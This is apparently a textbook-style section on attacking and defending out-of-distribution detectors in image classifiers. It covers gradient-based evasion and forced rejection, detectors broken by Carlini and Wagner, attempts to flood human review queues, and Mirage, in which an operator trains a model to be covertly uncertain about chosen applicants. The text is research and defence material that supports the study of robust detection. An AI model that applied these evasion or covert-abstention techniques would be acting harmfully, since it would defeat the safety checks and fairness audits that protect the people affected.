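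Finally, the number of refusals must not exceed what the fallback can handle. A team that can review 600 inputs a day could manage the 545 refusals in the base-rate example, but not the 1,436 that would follow if drift raised the refusal rate for ID inputs to 14%. The developer should decide in advance which inputs wait. If the developer instead lowered the threshold to clear the queue, and the system answered whatever the team had no time to read, it would answer the least familiar inputs along with the ordinary ones.

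## How attackers defeat detectors and thresholds

A threshold that works well on ordinary and unfamiliar inputs can still fail against inputs chosen to get past it. Nearly every score described so far is differentiable, so anyone with a copy of the model can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. An attacker can use this gradient to alter the image until its score crosses the fixed threshold.

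Small changes add up because an image has so many pixel values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1, and the gap between the leading logit and the others changes by 0.1, on average, per unit change in a value. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, can then move the gap by 3,072 × 0.1/255 ≈ 1.2 if every change moves the gap the same way.

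### Two attack objectives

Let B(x, ε) be the set of valid images whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. The limit ε keeps the alteration hard to see. For a system that abstains when D(p‖u), the divergence of its softmax output from uniform, falls below t, the two attacks are opposite problems:

- **Evasion** starts from an input the system should refuse and looks for the image x′ in B(x, ε) with the largest D(p(x′)‖u).
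- **Forced rejection** starts from an ordinary input and looks for the image in B(x, ε) with the smallest D(p(x′)‖u).

Either attack succeeds as soon as the score crosses t. With t = 1 nat, the ten-class classifier's scattered output, which has 0.5 on one class and the rest spread evenly, scores 0.51, so the system refuses it. To evade the detector, the attacker can raise the leading logit by 0.8, which lifts the top probability to 0.69 and the score to 1.00, just enough to be accepted. The concentrated output, with 0.91 on one class, scores 1.80, and to force a rejection the attacker has to lower its leading logit by about 1.5, which brings the score down to the threshold. With the gradient assumed above, changes of 1/255 per pixel value are enough for the evasion and 2/255 for the forced rejection.

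Attackers usually solve either problem with projected gradient descent. They take a small step in the direction given by the gradient, trim any change larger than ε, and repeat.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, use a different direction of the KL divergence for each attack. For evasion they minimise the entropy of the output p, which is the same as maximising D(p‖u), where u is the uniform distribution. For forced rejection they minimise the cross-entropy between u and p, which is the same as minimising D(u‖p). The switch avoids the vanishing gradient that D(p‖u) has at high confidence. In evasion, the gradient of D(p‖u) is zero when the output is exactly uniform, but an attacker can avoid this by raising the probability of one chosen class instead.

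An attacker who wants a real image of a 5 labelled as a 6 has to change the classifier's answer and keep the detector's score on the accepted side of the threshold. The attacker typically optimises a weighted sum of these two objectives.

### The first attack on the KL score

In their 2016 paper on adversarial images, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the KL score against this combined attack. Simple attacks of the time often stopped once the wrong class reached a probability of about 50%, which made the altered images easy to spot because ordinary images usually get higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also required the altered image to have a typical score. They measured the mean and standard deviation of D(p‖u) on correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, then added penalties that kept each altered image's score within a set distance of that mean. The attack had 1,000 steps to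 succeed.

| Permitted distance from the mean score | Success rate | Size of change (L2) | Largest change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.43 | 0.081 |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% | 1.38 | 0.103 |
| ½ standard deviation | 63% | 1.08 | 0.101 |
| ¼ standard deviation | 70% | 2.82 | 0.153 |

The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If the changes are spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 size of 0.43 is a change of about 2/255 per value, and 2.82 is about 13/255. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that an attacker could already bypass the detector, but only by altering the image more. They suggested combining several detectors, so that an attacker would have to make conspicuous changes to evade them all.

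Evading the detector was probably easier than the table suggests. Hendrycks and Gimpel required a score that was neither too low nor too high, while a detector with a single threshold accepts any high score. The success rate also rose from 63% to 70% when they tightened the limit from half a standard deviation to a quarter. A stricter limit cannot make the problem easier, so some of the failures under the looser limit must have come from the search rather than the detector.

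Hendrycks and Gimpel's preferred detector seemed much harder to evade. It used principal component analysis, which ranks directions in pixel space by how much the training images vary along them. Adversarial images varied abnormally along the lowest-ranked directions. When Hendrycks and Gimpel required their attack to produce images with normal variation along those directions, it failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

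### Ten detectors defeated

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke that detector and nine others, taken from seven papers. They found that the signal on MNIST came from border pixels, which are almost always zero in real digits but which typical attacks had changed slightly. An attacker who altered digits only along the high-ranked directions went undetected. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

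Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. One didn't know the detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew how the developer had trained it but had no access to the finished detector. Six detectors did much worse than their designers had believed even against the attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. Against the fully informed attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

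Carlini and Wagner's attack on a density score shows how an attacker uses a threshold. The detector estimated how typical an image's hidden features were of the predicted class and rejected images below a cut-off. They searched for the smallest change that produced the wrong label, and added a penalty that disappeared once the image was more typical than half of the training images. The penalty raised the average L2 change on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 the penalty was unnecessary because in 80% of cases the adversarial image already scored as more typical than the original.

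The two defences of Grosse and colleagues also failed. The extra class they added for adversarial examples caught 98.5% of the new attack's images on MNIST when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, the attack always succeeded and altered the images only 10% more. Their batch test, which had often detected earlier attacks from 50 altered inputs, failed to detect the new attack from 100 images on MNIST or 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The attacker had not tried to evade the batch test, but the new attack is stronger and makes smaller changes than the earlier ones.

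Keeping the detector secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of a protected model on each half, and used only the first copy to craft attacks on the second. Against the extra-class defence, the attack succeeded 98% of the time and altered inputs 4% more than the same kind of attack on an unprotected model.

A detector can seem partly robust because the attack used to test it was badly designed. One detector ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and rejected images whose predictions varied. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it with their standard combined objective, it still detected 60% of adversarial images. They found that the objective was badly scaled, wrote a new one that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did make the attack harder, since the alterations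 on CIFAR-10 had to be five times as large, but a person still could not see them.

Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a detector test it with the strongest known attacks, show that a fully informed attacker fails, and use datasets harder than MNIST. They also asked for the detection rate at a low rate of false alarms, preferably 1%, because a detector can have high overall accuracy and still refuse too many ordinary images. Good evaluations still follow these rules. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), for example, optimises a separate attack against each detector's score, checks that every altered image stays within the size limit, and reports how often the attack fooled the classifier, since a detector can look strong only because the attack was weak.

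### Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

Most of this early work altered ordinary images, but Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, altered out-of-distribution ones until a CIFAR-10 classifier confidently gave them a randomly chosen label. They didn't need a separate objective to fool the detectors they studied, because those detectors accept any image that the classifier labels with high confidence.

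One of these was ODIN, which divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly adjusts the pixels before taking the maximum softmax probability. The other was a network trained with Lee and colleagues' confidence loss on generated outliers. The table shows the share of altered images that each detector wrongly accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of ordinary images.

| Source of the unfamiliar images | ODIN, ε = 8/255 | ODIN, ε = 16/255 | Confidence loss, ε = 16/255 |
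|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 21.9% |

ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images from every source. How well it detected altered noise depended on the network, and with a different network the attack evaded it almost every time.

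The network trained with the confidence loss held up better, although it had missed only 16.5% of the ImageNet photographs before the attack. It is unclear how much of this resistance was real. When Sehwag and colleagues let the attacker change the image without limit, the detector still caught many of the results. The detector accepts 95% of ordinary images, so the attack must have failed to find images that would pass. They suspected that the network's gradients gave the attacker too little information. The 47.5% is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

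They also found that protecting a classifier on inputs near its training data doesn't protect it on other inputs. They tested a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on altered images with their correct labels. At ε = 8/255, attackers got the label they wanted on 23% of ordinary images but on 88% of random noise images.

Chen and colleagues added forced rejection, in which an attacker alters ordinary images so that the detector rejects them as unfamiliar. They also altered unfamiliar images to look ordinary. Each attack took ten steps and could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. Their results are for CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images.

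| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.6% | 10.3% | 51.7% | 100.0% |
| ODIN | 93.9% | 28.5% | 25.8% | 93.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.5% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 89.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 4.5% | 100.0% |

Outlier Exposure was the best of these detectors on unaltered images, but it gave almost no protection under attack. Training a network to be uncertain on a set of outliers doesn't make it uncertain on slightly altered versions of them.

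The last column somewhat overstates what evasion alone would achieve, because Chen and colleagues altered both kinds of image, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the altered ordinary images has to be very permissive. A developer who kept the original threshold would refuse many more ordinary images but accept fewer unfamiliar ones. The attack was much less damaging on a dataset of traffic signs, where Outlier Exposure's AUROC fell only from 99.9% to 96.1%. This may be because traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, so a tiny alteration has less effect.

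Chen and colleagues also tested adversarial images aimed only at the CIFAR-10 classifier. At the threshold that refuses 5% of ordinary images, these four detectors refused between 4% and 12% of the adversarial ones. Chen and colleagues argue that such images should count as in-distribution because the change is too small to alter what they show. On that view, a detector should accept them, and the developer needs another defence against the classifier's wrong answers.

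Newer experiments give much the same result. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked maximum softmax probability, energy and a simplified Mahalanobis distance on three datasets, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. They set the thresholds to refuse about 5% of ordinary images. Of the altered images that fooled the classifier, between 97% and 100% also passed the detector. They then trained a second network on attacks against it, and it let through between 51% and 57%. This training did not reliably help against an attack that limits the total L2 change instead of the change to each pixel. About 95% of those images got through on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers.

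### Combining three scores

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tests the idea that several detectors together are harder to evade than one. It combines an energy score, an estimate of how easily the classifier's decision would flip, and a measure of how much the output changes when the image is mirrored or cropped. It gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for that image. Under ten attacks aimed only at the classifier, TriScore had a higher average AUROC than 15 other detectors on each of four ImageNet networks, although its averages were modest, between 62% and 72%.

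Gursoy and Mansard then gave an attacker full access to the detector. The attacker took 40 steps with a limit of 4/255 on 2,000 images per network. It optimised a weighted sum of two objectives, a wrong label and a low TriScore. The table shows the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected when the threshold was set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

| Network | No weight on evasion | Best weight for the attacker | Heaviest weight on evasion |
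|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% | 21.6% |

On Swin-T, TriScore looked strongest against the attack that ignored it and was weakest against the one that took it into account. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the second column from the first. The first column is also an unstable measure of resistance to attackers who ignore the detector. Across the ten attacks in the main comparison, the same 5% threshold caught only 6% to 13% of the altered images.

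The last column shows how an evaluator could reach the wrong conclusion even with an adaptive attack. When the attack gives too much weight to evading the detector, it produces images that the detector accepts but the classifier often still labels correctly. An evaluator who tried only the heaviest weight would have reported that at least three quarters of attacks fail. Gursoy and Mansard tried six weights, and the best one differed between networks.

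Even their best results may understate the danger, because they ran the attack only once per image, without restarts, and had to approximate part of the gradient. They state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it. The images made to evade TriScore also evaded energy, maximum softmax probability and GradNorm at high rates, although they had not optimised the attack against those scores. Combining signals helps against attackers who don't know about the detector, but when all the signals are differentiable functions of the same network, an attacker who does know can push them all in the desired direction at once.

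### Overloading the fallback

Forced rejection can do harm even though the system never gives a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a slightly altered stop sign. The detector rejects it as unfamiliar, so the vehicle doesn't stop. Even if the fallback is safe, such as slowing down, an attacker can trigger it at will.

If people review the refused inputs, an attacker can overload the reviewers. In the earlier base-rate example, the system refused 545 of 10,000 inputs, and the team could review 600 a day. An attacker who submits another 100 inputs that the system refuses creates a backlog on the first day. Random noise would be enough, because the system would refuse it too. Altered ordinary images are harder to deal with, because a simple junk filter won't remove them and each one looks like a genuine case that deserves an answer.

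Sehwag and colleagues demonstrated a related attack on Clarifai's commercial content-moderation model, without access to its internals. They took 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise that the model had labelled "safe". By sending altered versions and observing the model's confidence, they got it to place every image in each of its four other categories, such as "explicit" or "drugs". This took about 3,000 queries on average. The model was giving wrong answers rather than abstaining, but the burden on human moderators is the same. That burden can also arise by accident. Sehwag and colleagues cite reports that London's Metropolitan Police had trouble with software for finding nude photographs because it kept flagging pictures of deserts.

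Attackers can also tamper with the training data. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues in which poisoned training examples cause a classifier to send many inputs to its fallback.

If the developer clears a review backlog by accepting more inputs automatically, evasion becomes easier. A developer who expects attacks can limit how many inputs each user may send to review, though an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit.

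### An operator who abuses abstention

The attacker may also be the organisation that runs the system. Rabanser and colleagues describe a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It trains its model to be uncertain about them, so the system sends them into a slow manual review or asks them for more documents. Regulators see few outright rejections, and the lender can say it was only being careful.

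Their method, called Mirage, uses the KL divergence much as training on outliers does, but applies it to chosen people. Outside the chosen group, the model trains with ordinary cross-entropy. Inside it, the loss is D(p‖q), where the target q gives the correct class a probability of

ε + (1 − ε)/K

and every other class (1 − ε)/K. Here ε is a small bonus for the correct answer, not a limit on pixel changes. For a loan model with two classes and ε = 0.2, the target is 0.6 for the correct class and 0.4 for the other. The model still gives the right answer, but any threshold above 0.6 makes the system abstain. The divergence from uniform is only 0.02 nats out of a possible 0.69, so the KL score would make it abstain too.

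Accuracy tests don't reveal the manipulation, as the table shows. The calibration gap is the difference between average confidence and accuracy for predictions in the targeted confidence range.

| Task | Group made uncertain | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want home improvement loans | 91.7% | 91.8% | 11 points |
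| High or low income | Married people in professional specialty jobs | 85.0% | 84.9% | 9 points |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9% | 57.0% | 33 points |

The proposed check is based on the last column. If a model is correct about 94% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, its confidence is too low. An auditor can detect this by grouping predictions on a reference dataset into confidence bands and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy. For loans, the measured gap was 11 points rather than the 34 between 60% and 94%, probably because applicants with genuinely uncertain outcomes fell into the same band.

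The operator may not want to show its model to an auditor, and the auditor can't just trust the confidence figures that the operator reports. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The operator first commits to one model, in a form that hides the model but prevents the operator from replacing it later. It then proves that this model produced the predictions on the reference data and that no band's calibration gap exceeds a published limit. The proof has to cover calibration because, as Rabanser and colleagues show, somebody can always build a network that behaves exactly like another one except for altered confidence in a chosen region. Such a network would pass a proof that checked only whether the model produced the predictions.

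The proof is practical for small models but requires a lot of time and communication for large ones. It took 0.4 seconds per record for the loan model and 333 seconds per photograph for the age model. A reference set of 1,000 photographs would take nearly four days and require about 1.3 terabytes of communication.

The check also depends heavily on the reference data. If the data includes few people from the targeted group, their suppressed confidence barely affects any band. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed members of that group, so an auditor needs some idea of whom the operator might want to exclude. A failed check doesn't prove dishonesty, because models are often badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as grounds for further investigation. The check also covers only abstention based on confidence. An operator could leave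 a group out of the training data and then refuse its members for being too far from that data, and the model's confidence scores could still be perfectly calibrated.

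## Detectors built to withstand attack

Most attacks on detectors work because a small change to an image can greatly alter the detector's score. Researchers have tried to limit this effect by training on attacked images, scoring many noisy copies of each input, and proving an upper bound on the classifier's confidence.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds an attack to each training step. The attack searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss on an image. The training step then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered image.

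ACET (Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training), which Hein and colleagues proposed together with their theorem about ReLU networks, attacks only the outliers. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, write its loss as

(average of −log p_y(x) on ID images) + λ · (average of max over δ of H(u, p(x + δ)) on outliers),

where p(x) is the softmax output for x, p_y is the probability of the correct label, u is the uniform distribution, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Maximising H(u, p) pushes the output for an outlier away from uniform, so the network learns to resist evasion. It gets no practice against forced rejection. The same is true of ATOM, which gives outliers an extra class and attacks some of them during training.

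Chen and colleagues proposed ALOE alongside their attacks in both directions. ALOE also attacks the ID images, so it replaces the first term with the average of max_δ [−log p_y(x + δ)] and keeps the second.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a two-dimensional example to show that a network must train on attacks against both known-class points and outliers to resist both. Two regions of the plane held the known classes and two held outliers, far enough apart for a perfect solution to exist. The network resisted both kinds of attack when trained on both, but when trained on one kind it resisted only that kind.

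Their own method, HALO, uses one term for the right output and another for keeping that output stable. The losses are

- for an ID image, −log p_y(x) + β · max over δ of D(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) + γ · (helper term);
- for an outlier, D(p(x)‖u) + β · max over δ of D(p(x)‖p(x + δ)).

The outlier loss has an overall weight of η, and the main experiments used β = 3, γ = 0.5 and η = 2.

The KL term compares the classifier's outputs before and after the attack. Suppose an attack changes the output for a cat from (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) to (0.09, 0.90, 0.01). The entropy stays the same, so an entropy-based detector would miss the attack, but the KL divergence is 1.86. The term therefore protects the classifier's answer as well as the detector's score. For an outlier, the output before the attack is close to uniform, so the attack that changes it most raises confidence.

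Adversarially trained networks tend to keep the same answer even when an image has changed by much more than ε, which lowers accuracy. HALO's helper term limits this effect. It doubles the attack's alteration, δ, and trains the network to give x + 2δ the label that an ordinary classifier gives x + δ, so that the answer can change once the alteration exceeds ε.

As published, the outlier loss uses D(p‖u), despite its weak gradient at high confidence, while the attacks in the tests use D(u‖p).

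### Results of adversarial training

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six sets of unfamiliar images. The attacks took 40 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives average AUROCs. ATD, the strongest competing detector, trains a separate discriminator on the features of an adversarially trained classifier.

| Method | No attack | Forced rejection | Evasion | Both attacks |
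|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

In the reported results, HALO beats the next best method by 3.15 points without an attack and by an average of 7.07 points under attack. Its lead is 8.99 points for forced rejection, 6.79 for evasion and 5.44 for both together. The comparison is with the best rival on each dataset, excluding Outlier Exposure and ATOM because neither resists both attacks. Without an attack, those two methods beat HALO by more than five points.

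HALO's 61.8% under both attacks is also not far above chance. Under the same attacks, it scored only 49% when the unfamiliar images were CIFAR-100 photographs. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, HALO averaged about 78% without an attack and 30% under both, well below chance. With German traffic signs as the familiar images and textures as the unfamiliar ones, it still reached 94% under both attacks, so a narrow task with distinctive classes seems much easier to protect.

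Most of HALO's advantage comes from training on outliers. In a separate experiment, a version trained without outliers or the helper term had an AUROC of 71.9% without an attack and 46.3% under both attacks. Adding outliers raised these figures to 90.2% and 58.8%, and the full method reached 92.0% and 60.4%.

All the figures measured under attack depend on how well the attacker searched. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) found that ACET and ATOM were much less robust than earlier tests had suggested. Training a network to give the same output all around an outlier can make the gradient there exactly zero, so an attack that follows the gradient stays at its starting point. Meinke and colleagues started their attacks from several points, including a lower-contrast copy of the image, and added an attack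 that needs no gradients.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein had earlier measured an AUROC of 88.0% for ACET on house numbers under evasion, in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). In the later tests, with the same limit of 0.01 per pixel value, the AUROC was 4.6%. The networks and outliers were also different. Meinke and colleagues found that some training runs with ACET or ATOM produced almost no robustness.

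HALO's results could be too favourable for the same reason. Meinke and colleagues got ATOM's AUROC on house numbers down to 24%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues got it down only to 51%, even though they let their attack change the images about three times as much. However, they also tested HALO with a gradient-free attack and with images made to fool ATD. Both did less damage than the main attack, which is some evidence that HALO's gradients were not simply hiding its weaknesses.

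### Adversarial training without outliers

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, train only on altered ID images, so they don't need a set of outliers. Their detector measures the distance from an input's features to those of a nearby training image. The network learns to arrange the features in two ways, on a sphere and in hyperbolic space, which suits tree-like hierarchies of classes.

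Adversarial training can make the loss very sensitive to small changes in the weights, which makes it hard for the network to learn good features. Their optimiser therefore moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

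For a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 95.8% without an attack and averaged 94.8% with five attacks included, compared with an average of 87.4% for ATD. Most of the benefit came from the adversarial training. Removing it lowered the average from 94.8% to 80.4%, while removing the special optimiser lowered it only to 94.5%.

These figures are weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker, because the five attacks are standard attacks on classifiers and none targets the distance score. Li and colleagues also tried attacks they call adaptive, but these adapt their step size, not their objective. A near-constant AUROC under such attacks may only mean that fooling the classifier does not move the features far.

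### Scoring noisy copies

Adversarial training requires a new network. ROSS, by Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, works on a finished one:

1. Make 25 copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise to each.
2. Compute an existing detection score for every copy. ROSS uses scores that are high for familiar inputs.
3. Find the median m of the 25 scores and their spread s, which is the median distance of the scores from m.
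4. Compare m with t, a level that the medians of 95% of held-out ID images exceed. If m is at most t, the final score is m. Otherwise it is t + (m − t)(1 + λ/s).

An attacker has to move the scores of many noisy copies at once to change the median. The spread is further evidence because Stoica and colleagues expect scores to vary more from copy to copy when the input is unfamiliar. With λ = 0.05 and t = 0.6, an input with a median of 0.8 gets a final score of 1.8 if its spread is 0.01, but 1.0 if its spread is 0.05. An input with a median of 0.5 gets no bonus, however steady its scores are, because some very unfamiliar images produce steadily low scores.

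Under this formula, the final score exceeds t exactly when the median does, so with the threshold set at t, the spread has no effect on which inputs the system refuses. The spread affects refusals only at stricter thresholds. On unaltered CIFAR-10 data, adding the spread to the median raised the average AUROC from 83.7% to 84.7% with one base score but lowered it from 87.5% to 84.4% with another.

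The next table gives average AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 network when an attacker alters one kind of image at a time. The base score, fDBD, estimates how far an input's features are from the boundaries between classes. PRO alters each input to lower its score before deciding.

| Score | Forced rejection, 2/255 | Evasion, 2/255 | Forced rejection, 8/255 | Evasion, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 76.2% | 69.5% | 35.5% | 17.9% |
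| PRO with fDBD | 82.7% | 74.9% | 54.1% | 19.6% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0% | 81.0% | 59.1% | 58.8% |

PRO helps mainly against forced rejection, while ROSS does about equally well in both directions. But at 8/255, ROSS is less than ten points above chance, and on a CIFAR-100 network it falls to between 42% and 45%.

Adding more noise increases protection up to a point, but makes ordinary images harder to recognise as familiar. These results use GEN, a score related to entropy, instead of fDBD.

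| Noise (standard deviation) | No attack | Forced rejection, 8/255 | Evasion, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues chose 0.1 and call the loss on ordinary data minimal, but it is more than six points compared with the lightest noise.

The attacks in these tables targeted the base score and ignored the smoothing, so they were not adaptive. Stoica and colleagues argue that ignoring the smoothing gives the attacker a more precise gradient, since a gradient averaged over noisy copies is noisy. They also report one attack aimed at ROSS, with five noisy copies and a limit of 4/255, which left the AUROC about three points higher than the ordinary attack did.

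The published figures for ROSS are best read as upper limits on its robustness. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can always use the ordinary attack, so an informed attack that does worse than the ordinary one has not found the best alteration. Carlini and Wagner had to replace a badly scaled objective before they could break a detector that relied on random variation.

### A proven ceiling on confidence

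A certificate covers every alteration within a limit, including those that no known attack would find, so its guarantee does not depend on the attacker's skill. Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained certificates for OOD detection with interval bound propagation, which computes upper and lower bounds on the value of every unit in the network.

Suppose two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker may change each by 0.01. A unit in the first layer computes 2 × (first pixel) − 3 × (second pixel) + 0.1, which is 0.5 for the original image. Its highest possible value combines the highest first pixel with the lowest second one:

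2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.19 + 0.1 = 0.55.

The lowest value is 0.45 and the highest is 0.55. The ReLU leaves both unchanged because they are positive, so the next layer starts from that interval. The bounds become looser with depth because the calculation lets every unit take its worst value at once, even if no single image could produce that combination.

At the last layer, the same calculation gives an upper bound U_kl on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. The probability of class k is then at most

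1 / Σ over l of exp(−U_kl).

If a classifier has ten classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 1, its confidence cannot rise above 1/(1 + 9 × 0.37) ≈ 0.23. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on one photograph of a chimpanzee stays below 22.7% under any change of up to 0.01 per pixel that an attacker makes.

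Few networks have useful bounds unless they are trained to have them. GOOD, a method by Bitterwolf and colleagues, adds log(U²/2 + 1) to the loss for each outlier, where U is the largest of the bounds. The logarithm keeps the huge bounds at the start of training from dominating the rest of the loss. One version applies the bound only to the 80% of outliers in each batch that are easiest to certify, because the outlier set contained some images of the training classes.

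They measured the result with a guaranteed AUROC, computed by replacing the confidence on each OOD image with its proven upper bound. When the familiar images were house numbers and each pixel value could change by up to 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 97% on all four test sets. When the familiar images were MNIST digits and the changes could reach 0.3, it was 99% for greyscale photographs but only 3% for handwritten letters. Changes that large can turn many letters into something close to a digit, so a strong guarantee may not be possible for letters.

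### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

GOOD needs a shallow network to keep its bounds tight, which limits accuracy. Meinke and colleagues therefore certify a small separate network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability d(x) that an input is familiar. Their method, ProoD, combines it with an ordinary classifier's output q(x) as

p(x) = d(x) · q(x) + (1 − d(x)) · u.

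An ideal classifier with Outlier Exposure would produce the same kind of mixture. No entry of q can exceed 1, so the confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · d_max, where K is the number of classes and d_max is the interval bound on d around the input. If d_max is 0.2 and there are ten classes, the confidence cannot exceed 0.28, even if an attacker completely controls the classifier.

The discriminator has only five layers, and training uses the upper bound for outliers but ordinary outputs for ID images. It also fixes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved, because the weights in its last layer are all negative. As an input moves far from the data, the units before that layer grow, so d falls towards zero and the combined output approaches uniform.

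The table compares CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers when evasion can change each pixel value by up to 0.01.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC under evasion | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% version | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

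ProoD loses almost no performance on unaltered images. Its last two columns differ by less than a point, so neither a better attack nor a better proof could change the result much. GOOD's actual robustness may lie anywhere between 43% and 77%.

The developer can accept a weaker guarantee in return for better ordinary performance by shifting the discriminator. In the CIFAR-10 version, Meinke and colleagues multiplied the odds that an input is familiar by about 20. This raises a bound of 1% on d to 17%, and the ceiling on confidence from 11% to 25%. Used alone and unshifted, the discriminator had a better guarantee on house numbers, 65.6%, but its AUROC without an attack was only 72.6%.

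On photographs of nine types of animal from ImageNet, the guaranteed AUROC was 57% for flowers, 66% for cars and 67% for aircraft. On CIFAR-100 it was between 9% and 23%, which only rules out total failure. Meinke and colleagues also found that no current method, including theirs, gave a useful bound on FPR95. A developer who sets the usual threshold therefore cannot prove that it will stop a worthwhile share of altered inputs.

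The certificate covers only evasion, and it applies to an image the tester already knows is OOD. In operation, the system receives an image that an attacker may already have altered, and a high upper bound around that image does not show whether the original was a cat or a teapot.

### Randomised smoothing

Certificates can also come from randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the version that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 to hide details of a person's data. The paper contrasts bound propagation, whose guarantee is deterministic, with randomised smoothing, whose guarantee can fail with a probability up to a limit that the developer chooses.

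The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and counts the labels. From the count for the most common label, it computes a lower confidence limit a on how often that label would occur among all possible noisy copies. If a is above one half, no alteration with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(a)

can change which label is most common, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. If a is one half or less, the system abstains.

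Suppose σ is 0.25 and the failure probability is 0.1%. If 990 of 1,000 copies receive the label "cat", a is about 0.976 and R is about 0.49. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each pixel value by a little over 2/255. If only 540 copies receive the label, a falls just below one half and the system abstains, even though "cat" is still the most common answer. More copies would allow larger certificates and fewer abstentions, but each copy needs another run of the classifier.

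This kind of abstention detects unstable labels rather than unfamiliar inputs. If the classifier calls 990 of the 1,000 noisy copies of a teapot "cat", the teapot gets the same certificate as a real cat. The certificate also does not rule out forced rejection, because an attacker may reduce the majority for "cat" until the system can no longer confirm it from the copies. Meinke and colleagues cite earlier work that used randomised smoothing to certify OOD detection itself, with networks that predict Dirichlet distributions, but those detectors performed much worse than the best detectors even without an attack.

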